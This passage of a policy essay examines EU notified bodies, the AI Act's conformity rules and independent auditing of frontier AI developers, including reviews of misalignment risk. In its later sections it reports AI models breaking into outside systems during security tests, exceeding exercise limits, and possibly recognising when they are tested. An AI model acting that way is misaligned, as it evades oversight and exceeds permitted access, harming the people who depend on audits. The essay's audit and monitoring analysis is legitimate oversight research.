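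The effect is probably uneven, because notified bodies, unlike the auditors in Gujarat, can guess which of their assessments will attract scrutiny. A notified body that assesses a slightly modified hip replacement can be nearly certain that no panel will comment. The prospect of comment therefore gives it a reason to be careful mainly with novel devices, where it would probably be careful anyway. The random sample suggested above would help here too, because any file could then be reviewed.

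No study has measured whether the prospect of expert review improves notified bodies' reports. Researchers could test this by asking independent experts to grade the reports without knowing which devices were subject to Article 54. If the reports on implants that went to the panels were no better than those on similar exempted devices, the prospect of review would seem to make little difference.

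### The 2025 proposal

The Commission's planned reform would narrow the panels' role in checking notified bodies and widen their role as advisers. Article 54 would no longer cover drug-delivering devices, only class III implants. This would save little work, since only two of the 36 devices that notified bodies did not exempt in the year to June 2023 were drug-delivering devices.

A new exemption could matter much more. It would let a notified body skip the panel if a harmonised standard (a technical standard that the EU recognises as a way to comply with the law) covers the principles of clinical evaluation for that type of device. Referrals might then fall, as they did for diagnostics. By June 2023 the panels had received 16 files on diagnostics, but none since July 2022 (da Rocha Dias, 2023). The files probably stopped because the EU adopted common specifications for many class D tests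 in July 2022. Whether it is safe to skip the panel depends on how demanding and precise the specifications are.

Team-NB objects to this exemption, even though it would spare its members some work. It argues that the EU was slow to produce standards in the MDR's first years and should fix that before basing exemptions on them. It also warns that a standard with a clinical section may not cover every clinical question or every claim a manufacturer makes. Both points are sound, and they deserve more weight than Team-NB's objections to losing audit fees, because its members have less to gain from them.

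Team-NB does not object to the exemption for modified devices. By its account, however, the proposal no longer says that the same manufacturer must have made the original device. If the Commission intends to drop that condition, a company could avoid the panel by modifying a competitor's implant, which it might know much less about than its own.

The European Commission would also broaden the expertise on the panels, which could answer part of Watson and Richmond's criticism. The panels would advise on whether a product counts as a medical device, on disputes about risk classes, and on which devices deserve special treatment because they are breakthroughs or are meant for rare conditions. The Commission could charge fees for scientific advice, with lower rates for small companies.

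Advising manufacturers early may well do more good than criticising them later. In the European Commission's survey of notified bodies, 71 per cent said more than half of the clinical and performance reports they receive are incomplete or inaccurate. Many companies clearly need help before they design their studies, even if notified bodies exaggerate the problem because they have some interest in blaming manufacturers for slow certification. EMA's pilot for such advice completed 17 cases in 2024 and nine in 2025, which is very few for an industry of this size.

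### Closer contact between panels and notified bodies

Team-NB mainly asks that a panel talk with the notified body before issuing a negative opinion. It says the two sides now have so little contact that they can misunderstand each other, especially in complex cases. Under its proposal, either side could ask for clarification, and anonymous summaries of these exchanges would be published so that others could learn from them. The MDR already lets a panel ask the notified body to present its conclusions, and according to EMA, the secretariat said at their first joint workshop that it was considering more direct contact.

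Letting the notified body discuss the panel's draft opinion with the panel could prevent some mistakes, since a panel that misreads a file may demand a pointless study. But panel members might soften their criticism of the notified body's work to reach agreement. Publishing the panel's first draft alongside its final opinion would reduce that risk, but publishing anonymous summaries would not, because nobody could connect them to a particular notified body.

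Team-NB also wants notified bodies' own staff to sit on the panels, although current rules bar advisers who have an interest in a notified body. Under its plan, these experts would serve as individuals and stay out of cases involving devices their employer had assessed or was due to assess. They would bring some of the technical knowledge the panels lack, but they would also be judging their employer's competitors, knowing that people from those competitors might judge their employer next. Few notified bodies handle the most complex implants, so the same doubt arises as with the Big Four accounting firms. Engineers and toxicologists from universities or public laboratories could provide the missing knowledge without raising that doubt.

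## Applying the safeguards to notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires notified bodies for only a small group of AI systems, and its own rules for those bodies lack most of the safeguards that lawmakers added to device regulation after PIP. Those safeguards still apply to AI in medical devices through the MDR, but not to biometric systems.

### Which systems need a notified body

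The Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, and Article 43 determines who checks that a system meets them. Many high-risk systems are products or parts of products. An AI system belongs in this group if it is a product such as a toy, a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU product law already requires an outside assessment of that product. The provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, then follows the procedure in that product law, and the notified body checks the AI requirements along with the law's other requirements. Software that looks for bleeding in brain scans is a typical case.

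Other systems are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Providers assess these systems themselves, except in biometrics, which here means identifying people at a distance, sorting them into categories or inferring their emotions. A notified body must assess a biometric system unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards, in which case the provider can assess it. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

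The link to product law leaves some odd gaps. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the MDR requires no outside assessment for most custom-made devices. AI in these devices therefore falls outside the high-risk rules, even if it is diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient. The four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of certifiers.

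### Later dates and few designated bodies

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for biometrics, hiring and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally need to comply only if their design changes significantly.

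Each member state needs a notifying authority to designate notified bodies and a market surveillance authority to police the market. By 17 June 2026, nine countries had designated both authorities, 12 had partly done so and six had designated neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act.

There is no reliable count of the notified bodies designated under the Act so far, but the number is probably very small. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* reports that the German testing company DEKRA was the first to gain accreditation for biometric AI. Accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, but a member state still has to designate it. In its March 2026 position paper, *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision*, the German medical technology association BVMed complained that notified bodies authorised under the Act were not yet available. Notified bodies have also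 warned that some countries are late in appointing the authorities that must designate them, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

The July law offers a temporary way round this. A notified body for medical devices or other products can assess the AI in them under its existing designation, if its authority has already checked its independence and its competence in AI. It must apply for a designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the law's preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months, so it would end about six months before the rules for products apply. Manufacturers will want most of their certificates in those six months, so an authority that is slow to designate bodies could seriously delay certification.

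### The attempt to move medical devices

Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. The Act applies directly to AI in products covered by Section A, which include medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, and the EU has to write similar requirements into the product laws instead.

Device manufacturers wanted to move medical devices to Section B so that they would have to follow only one set of rules. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted for the move by a large majority, according to Medical Device Network. National governments preferred to keep both sets of rules for devices and prevailed, as the industry association MedTech Europe (2026) acknowledged with some regret, but machinery did move to Section B.

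Medical devices got a smaller concession. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can then limit the Act's overlapping requirements, such as those on risk management and documentation. It cannot use this power to limit Article 43, which provides for assessment by a notified body.

The Commission's December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR could still move medical devices to Section B, but Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on it. Several governments support a single framework for devices with AI, according to Agence Europe's *Medical devices, EU Member States support simplification of rules*. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, the testing companies' association, warned against using the MDR reform as a pretext for taking medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members hope to earn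 fees from AI assessments, so it has a financial interest in the outcome.

Deutsche Sozialversicherung (2026), which represents Germany's social insurers, has less to gain from the audits. It wants lawmakers to consider carefully whether lighter rules for devices are justified, because there is still no reliable public data on matters such as product withdrawals and shortages.

The manufacturers' objection to duplication is reasonable, since two laws that require similar documents in different forms mostly create paperwork. But the same reform would abolish the MDR's minimum of one unannounced audit every five years. If both changes passed, notified bodies would no longer have to make routine surprise visits to companies that sell medical AI, and they would lose their rights under the AI Act to access training data unless the EU added these to device law. The consumer organisation BEUC's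 demand for surprise audits without a specific cause therefore matters for AI devices too.

### Annex VII and the MDR compared

Annex VII, which the July law left unchanged, sets out the Act's procedure for notified bodies. According to the European Commission's online text of *Annex VII*, the notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of each AI system. After certification, it carries out surveillance under point 5. The table compares these rules with those for medical devices.

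| | MDR | AI Act, Annex VII |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | At least once a year | "Periodic", with no set interval |
| Surprise audits | At least one every five years | Not mentioned |
| Product tests after certification | Compulsory as part of surprise audits | Optional |
| Lead auditor | Normally at most three years in a row | No limit |
| Second expert opinion | For some high-risk devices, mostly implants | None |
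| Training data | No specific right of access | Full access where relevant and necessary |

Annex VII is stronger on access before certification. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. But once the system is on the market, the notified body can meet its obligations with announced audits and no tests, much as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP.

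Annex VII of the AI Act does not mention unannounced visits, although the old device directive did, and so does the EU's general template for product laws, on which the annex is largely based. But the annex does not forbid them. Providers must let the notified body into the premises where they design, develop and test their systems, and nothing in point 5 entitles them to advance notice.

Courts might also extend the *Schmitt* judgment to AI, because the AI Act contains a similar duty to suspend or withdraw certificates. A notified body that ignored clear warnings would therefore be taking a legal risk, but no court has yet ruled on this.

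The July law did close one gap. Under the original Act, if a company put AI in its products, the notified body had to audit the company's quality management system only if the relevant product law required that audit. Jacobs and colleagues criticised this because AI systems can change in use and behave unpredictably, so a single inspection of the product is inconclusive. They also warned that the Commission's first draft of the July law would allow some notified bodies to audit the company without examining the AI system. The final version requires both the audit and the examination, and extends the surveillance in point 5 to AI in Section A products.

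For medical AI, the AI Act's rules come on top of the MDR, so the MDR's surprise audits, compulsory tests and limit on lead auditors still apply. For biometric systems, only Annex VII applies. The quickest remedy would be for the Commission to recommend, as it did for medical devices in 2013, that notified bodies write surprise visits and product tests into their contracts. This wouldn't require a change in the law, but notified bodies could ignore the recommendation.

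### Public inspectors and the choice of notified body

Market surveillance authorities have much stronger powers than notified bodies. They can inspect a company's premises without notice, buy products under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74 of the amended AI Act (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lets them do some of this remotely and gives them access to training data and, if other checks have proved insufficient, to source code.

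The July law gives similar powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office now also supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office's inspectors can enter premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A company that refuses an inspection ordered by formal decision can face penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it continues to refuse.

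However, no authority has to use these powers at any particular rate, and France's regulator did not use its own at PIP for years. A country that has not yet designated an authority is unlikely to do better. National device regulators, not the AI Office, still supervise AI in medical devices.

The July law also changes how some providers get a notified body. If a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the work to a notified body. The notified body acts on the Commission's behalf and can lose the work immediately if it performs badly.

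This resembles the reform in Gujarat, because an auditor can no longer win the work by being lenient to the company it audits. It will apply to few systems, mainly biometric ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or that form part of a large platform. The provider still pays the notified body directly, and the law does not fix the fee, require random selection or provide for back-checks. Even so, it is a promising precedent, and the Commission could strengthen it by drawing the notified body by lot from those qualified.

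### What to sample when every copy is identical

Unlike factory-made implants, copies of the same software are identical, so testing a second copy on the same data reveals almost nothing new. But software varies in other ways, and each requires a different kind of sample.

Take an invented company whose software detects bleeding in brain scans. It runs in 200 hospitals, and the company updates it every month.

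If a company releases 60 versions of an AI system over five years, an auditor who visits once and tests only the version in use sees one of the 60. But if the company keeps every version, the auditor can test all of them as they were released, whereas a factory could not reproduce last year's implants that exactly.

Some hospitals may have missed an update, changed the sensitivity of the alarm or connected a scanner that the company never tested. If 20 of the 200 hospitals have such a problem, an auditor must check 27 randomly chosen hospitals for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 20.

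The auditor has to sample patients' scans to find out how well the software works. Suppose the notified body certified a version that detects 95 per cent of bleeds, and a later update reduces this to 90 per cent. In a test on 100 scans with confirmed bleeding, the software would detect about 90, with a margin of error of roughly 6 percentage points either way, so the result would still be compatible with the certified 95 per cent. With 400 scans, the margin shrinks to about 3 points, which is enough to reveal the decline.

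If one brain scan in 20 shows bleeding, the auditor would need about 8,000 ordinary scans to find 400 with a bleed. Drawing from cases that doctors have already confirmed is easier, but it leaves out bleeds that the doctors missed. The auditor must also test scans without a bleed, because software that flagged every scan would detect every bleed.

Even a large sample can miss a problem that affects few patients. If one scanner produces 2 per cent of the scans, a random sample of 400 bleeds will include only about eight from it. The auditor should therefore draw extra scans from unusual scanners and from patient groups for whom the software might work less well.

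The auditor also has to keep the test scans secret, because a company that knows them can train its software to do well on them. Software could also, in theory, recognise that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's did. The auditor can reduce these risks by replacing some of the scans each year and choosing ones that look like those the hospitals handle every day.

### A surprise visit to a software company

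A surprise audit of this company would mainly involve checking records, but the auditors should first note which version of the software is running at several hospitals. If they started at the company's office and the software runs on the company's own servers, an engineer could restore the certified version in minutes while they waited at reception.

Notified bodies can use a digital fingerprint to check whether a hospital is running the certified version of the software. The fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so matching fingerprints mean the software is the same. The check takes seconds and does not reveal how the software works, which avoids most arguments about trade secrets.

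At the company, the auditors would pick a recent update and trace its history, as device auditors trace an implant to its drum of gel. They would look for the approval to release it, the test results supporting that approval, and the records of the data used to train it. They would also compare totals. If hospital records show 12 updates in a year and the company's release log lists nine, the company has to explain the other three. A company that claims to have trained its software on 100,000 scans should have agreements with hospitals that cover about that many.

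The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but companies and hospitals generally need to keep these logs for only six months. Suppose a company uses an uncertified version for three months every year. If it knows that auditors come each December, it can do this from January to March and lawfully delete the logs before the audit. If the auditors come on a random date and check only the version in use, they have a 25 per cent chance of catching the company. If they also read the previous six months of logs, the chance rises to 75 per cent.

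If the company had to keep its logs for a year and could not alter them, even an announced annual audit would catch it. For software, reliable records can therefore provide much of the benefit of an unannounced audit. The notified body could require the company to send it the fingerprint of each version on the day of release, so that nobody could rewrite the list of versions later.

Point 5 of Annex VII does not give the notified body a right to enter hospitals or other places where customers use the system. It would need the customers' agreement or the help of a public authority. Providers could make this easier by including auditor access in their sales contracts.

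### Monthly updates

Under Annex VII, a provider must tell the notified body before it makes a change that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body then decides whether to add the change to the existing certificate or start a new assessment. The MDR has its own rules for approving device changes. If the notified body took two months over each monthly update, several versions would soon be waiting, and patients might have to use software with a known fault in the meantime.

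The Act partly solves this by letting a provider describe future changes in its original application. If the system continues to learn in use, changes within that plan do not require a new assessment. For the brain scan software, the plan might allow the company to retrain it on new scans as long as it still detects at least 95 per cent of bleeds. It is less clear that the exemption covers software that engineers retrain at the office and release as an update. The Commission should settle this before 2028, because many companies update their software this way.

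Such a plan makes surveillance more important, because nobody outside the company approves each version. The notified body could automatically test every update on its secret set of scans and investigate only when the result fell below the agreed level. This would be a better safeguard than one surprise visit in five years, and each test would cost very little once the notified body had collected the scans.

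Software sold before August 2028 is exempt from the new rules until the company significantly changes its design. This gives the company a reason to postpone useful improvements or to describe a big change as a series of small ones. Comparing the current version with the one sold in 2028 would reveal such a change better than looking at each update separately.

### Rotation, back-checks and second opinions

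Rotation would be difficult to apply because few people understand both AI and the products that contain it. The July law makes designations quite specific, with separate codes for kinds of product, kinds of biometric system and technologies such as image analysis or generative AI. A company that needs a particular combination may find only a few suitable notified bodies. Forcing the company to switch every few years could leave it with one that lacks the necessary competence, or with none. The MDR's three-year limit for lead auditors is more realistic, and the Commission could recommend it for biometric systems too, with exceptions for small notified bodies.

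Back-checks look much more promising. A second laboratory could rerun a random part of the notified body's tests on the same version of the software. The pollution readings in Gujarat varied from day to day, but software given the same scan twice should return the same or nearly the same answer, so a large difference between the two laboratories' results would be hard to explain innocently. The notified body would have to keep the software version, the scans and its results, which would cost little compared with storing implants.

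A back-check of this kind would show whether the notified body reported its tests truthfully, but not whether it chose good tests. Judging the choice of tests requires an expert opinion. The MDR's expert panels will rarely give opinions on AI, because they deal mainly with implants, and the AI Act has no equivalent for its notified bodies. The scientific panel created by the Act mainly advises on general-purpose models. National authorities could instead ask radiologists and AI specialists to review a few randomly chosen assessments each year.

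### Access and cost

The notified body's access to the AI system is more restricted than its access to the data. It can examine the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine the system's behaviour, only after exhausting all other reasonable means and making a reasoned request. Annex VII gives it no explicit right to source code. These limits protect valuable secrets and should not matter much for the checks described here, since the auditor can use fingerprints, logs and secret test scans without reading the code. They matter more if someone has hidden a function in the system that recognises tests.

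Access is harder when a company builds its product on a model rented from a larger developer. The developer might change the model, and therefore the product, without the company noticing. The July law requires them to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply, and allows fines for breaches. A notified body could ask for a clause requiring the developer to announce every change, though a small company may have little power to insist on one.

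The cost will also be hardest on small providers. Based on the Commission's figures for device audits, a one-day remote audit would cost a small company about €7,200, or just over €1,400 a year if done once every five years. Most companies that can pay for certification could afford that.

Good test data could cost more. If a radiologist needs five minutes to check each scan, 400 scans take about 33 hours, and a careful notified body would want at least two radiologists to check each one. But the same scans can test every company's software for detecting bleeds, so notified bodies could share a collection and split the cost. A public laboratory would probably be the best place to keep the collection, because the laboratory would have no clients to please.

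To help small companies, the July law lets them submit simplified documentation, which notified bodies must accept. This saves work but leaves the auditor less to read before certification. Testing the software itself could partly make up for that, and would be a better use of a small company's money than preparing a longer file.

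## Applying the safeguards to auditors of frontier AI models

The AI Act's notified bodies do not certify frontier models. Outside experts examine some of these models, but mostly at the developer's invitation, and the developer usually decides what they can see and publish.

### Who audits, and on what terms

METR, an American non-profit, tests what frontier models can do and reviews their developers' safety claims. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk of AI agents working inside these companies acting against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the pilot.

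In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names as evaluators SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this kind at OpenAI, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). Some governments also test models, most prominently the UK through its AI Security Institute (AISI).

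Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators stationed inside a company can follow a model through training, see how managers make decisions about it and talk to the staff. There are no agreed standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report.

There is also no settled way to pay auditors. METR raises money from donors. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it for money or operations. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, but it also earns money by helping clients deploy AI. That gives it some interest in the models getting good reviews, which is a milder form of the conflict of interest Arthur Andersen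 had at Enron.

Outside evaluation is becoming less voluntary in the United States. Anthropic and other companies have signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's superintelligence group, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. But developers still choose their own auditors, and a company in a hurry has an incentive to pick one it expects to get along with.

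*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The lack of authority is the harder problem to fix. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators station in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

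### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part of the report covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low in its previous report to low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is.

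Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

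That is much less reassuring than "low" suggests, because if limited ability keeps the risk down, the protection shrinks as models become more capable.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not compare its claims with the company's logs. A notified body is in the same position when it reads only a manufacturer's file. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

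METR reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI could automate research and development (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. On Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

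Two more METR publications, both dated 5 November, drew on far more internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

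| METR's review | What METR worked from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October, misalignment | Anthropic's internal report only | Risk probably low, but the report far from adequate |
| November, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but early-warning threshold plausibly crossed |

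Better access came with heavier redaction. In the November assessment of research speed, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that redactions had affected the evidence and describe in general terms what was missing. That is a reasonable compromise, but outsiders have to trust METR's reasoning because they cannot check it.

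METR does well on truthful reporting, since it published criticism that Anthropic could have blocked. But an accountant who thought a company's profit was probably right but its records were inadequate would normally qualify the audit report, and lenders would react. METR has no certificate to withhold, and Anthropic did not have to act on METR's findings.

### Proposals to make auditors independent

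*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a full system of private audits. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using secure access to confidential information. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release, and poor security or bad decisions can lead to harm even when test results are good.

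The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out important deception by the company only at the fourth level. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, so no frontier audit today can exclude a fraud like PIP's.

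Three of the proposals for independence deal with the relationship between auditor and client. Standard terms of engagement would stop a developer from shopping around for an auditor that accepts tighter limits. Each developer now negotiates its own contract, and the terms can vary considerably. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review, but could only redact non-public information from the assessment that METR published 16 days later.

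Cooling-off periods would make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Job moves in the small world of AI policy illustrate the need. By the time the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a paper on California's frontier AI law, one of Ziosi's dozen co-authors had moved to Anthropic and a member of the paper's advisory group had moved to OpenAI. Neither was an auditor, but evaluators have similar skills and job prospects. A long cooling-off period could discourage good people from becoming evaluators, so it would probably have to come with better pay. It also wouldn't address friendships between auditors and developers' staff.

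Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The simplest would be a common fund that each frontier developer pays into according to its revenue or computing power, and that pays the auditor a fixed amount whatever it finds. Insurers or the government could also pay, though an insurer would care mainly about losses it covers, and government funding would depend on annual budgets.

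They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the American regulator of accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Several of the contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain from a larger market for audits. But self-interest probably doesn't explain why they would propose a body that could end their employers' right to audit.

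### Surprise inside an AI company

A developer that knows when evaluators are coming could switch on extra monitoring or avoid scheduling certain experiments during the visit. It is much harder to prepare for evaluators who work there all year, and the chance of detection never falls to zero, as it could between visits. But these evaluators may start to think like the developer's own staff, which is a reason to rotate them.

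Even if the developer gets no notice of an audit, the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Records of ordinary work partly avoid this problem, because nobody set up the work as a test. An unscheduled check could start with a random hour from the past month. The systems that allocate computing power would supply a list of everything that ran on the company's computers in that hour, and the evaluator would look for the matching logs. A job with no log would be like an implant with no delivery note for its gel. The evaluator could then check which version of the model ran each job and whether the company's monitoring covered it.

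Monitoring needs a separate test. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that evaluators examine a developer's claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of AI and would detect an agent acting on its own. An evaluator could insert a harmless imitation of such behaviour without telling the staff on duty and see whether anyone raises the alarm. A few senior people would have to know about the drill so that the company does not shut down its systems in response.

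One case at Anthropic shows why evaluators should choose for themselves which records to examine. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did), the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January.

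Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake, and it disclosed the result. But if METR had received only the original 141,000 transcripts, it could have read every one without learning of the fourth incident. A list drawn from the computing records would have been more reliable. The case also suggests that outside review can improve a company's own checks, although one case is little evidence of how often that happens.

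### Sampling rare failures

Frontier models serve so many people that even a very rare failure can happen often. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 uses. By the detection formula for random samples, the number of uses an auditor must test for 95 per cent confidence of seeing at least one failure is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

If a model fails once in every 10,000 requests and handles 100 million a day, it will fail about 10,000 times a day. An auditor who tries 1,000 similar requests has only a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and would need to try about 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance.

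Running 30,000 short questions is cheap, but 30,000 long tasks at $20 each would cost $600,000. Reading and judging the answers at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, so auditors will have to use AI for most of this work. If the AI recognises only half of the failures, the sample must double to about 60,000.

Common failures take far fewer tests to detect. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, 13 runs would have given a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

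Random sampling is also a poor way to find a few serious events in a huge archive. After discovering the fourth security incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If each incident had occupied a single transcript, a random sample of 30,000 would have had about a one in 4,000 chance of including any of them.

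A random sample could still check the search. An auditor could draw 30,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. If none showed a problem, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 10,000 of those set aside did. Up to about 47,000 transcripts could still show problems, so the auditor should also try other search terms and use a reviewing model from a different developer.

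### Is the public using the audited model?

Evaluators often test a model before its release, but the developer may later change it, add instructions or run a compressed version that costs less. An auditor can sample the version customers receive by buying access as an ordinary customer, much as a regulator buys a product in a shop. The account must not be traceable to the auditor, because the developer could otherwise give it special treatment.

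The auditor compares the two versions by asking the audited copy and the public service the same questions many times. Models usually vary their wording at random, so a single different answer does not show that the versions differ. Suppose the audited copy answers "blue" to a question about colours 30 per cent of the time and the public service 40 per cent. With about 360 answers from each, a standard statistical test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Using many different questions makes the comparison more sensitive, provided the auditor corrects for the greater chance of a false alarm.

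A difference may have an innocent cause, such as a new safety filter, so auditors should ask the company about it before making any accusation. Missing a real change is more worrying. A changed model could answer everyday questions exactly as before and behave differently only when someone asks for help with a weapon. The comparison therefore has to include dangerous requests, and auditors need legal protection to make them. Brundage and colleagues recommend such protection for auditors who follow good practice. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption, such as the version of the model, no longer holds.

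Tests written by an auditor may still differ from what customers really do. Randomly sampling real conversations would fill that gap but raises privacy problems. The company could let an auditor's software examine a random sample on the company's computers and release only totals and a few anonymised cases. The auditor should draw the sample and add extra conversations from less common languages and professions.

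### Who should audit whom

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. Few organisations have the skill to audit them, so developers could soon run out of candidates if they were required to change evaluators every year. A new evaluator would also have to learn how the company trains its models and where it keeps its logs. Evidence from company accounts suggests errors are more likely in an auditor's first year.

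On the other hand, knowledge of a particular model goes out of date quickly, so less useful knowledge is probably lost when an evaluator leaves than when an accountant does. Fixed, non-renewable terms of about three years, with a few months of overlap between outgoing and incoming evaluators, seem a sensible compromise.

A lottery would more directly stop developers from choosing their evaluators. As in Gujarat, a public body could assign evaluators by lot, pay them from a pool and have someone else repeat part of their work. The lottery would have to exclude pairs with financial or close personal ties. With five developers and perhaps six or eight qualified evaluators, that might leave a developer with only two or three possible evaluators, but the developer still could not reward one for being lenient.

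Back-checks could begin before any lottery. A second evaluator would rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, without the first knowing which ones. Suppose the first reports that the model misbehaved in 2 per cent of 1,000 runs and the second finds 5 per cent in another 1,000. That gap is more than three times what chance would typically produce, so the two evaluators would have to explain it. They might, for example, have set up the test differently. An evaluator's judgement is harder to back-check, because METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence in the November assessment.

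### A second opinion before the next model

The decision to release a model seems important enough for a second opinion. So does the decision to let a much stronger model help build its successor, since mistakes there could carry over into later models before anyone outside the company sees them.

A second opinion can affect a decision only if it arrives before the decision is made. METR's opinion on automated research came out on 5 November and concerned models that existed on 15 July. If those models had crossed the early-warning threshold, Anthropic could have been using them for almost four months before the public heard of METR's doubts.

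In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR's reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published its August report, so the proposed wait looks long enough to review documents. It may be too short for evaluators who also want to run new tests, unless they have been inside the company from the start.

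The second group of experts should receive the full evidence, including what the company withholds from the public, and should be able to delay the decision. The EU's expert panels for medical devices neither receive the full evidence nor have the power to delay a decision. Five developers produce few enough major models for a panel to review every one, so frontier AI would not need a filter like the one that keeps most implants from reaching the EU panels.

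If the US government had a formal power to stop releases, much of the work would fall to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that this power would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that, with so few developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

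### What current law and pending bills would require

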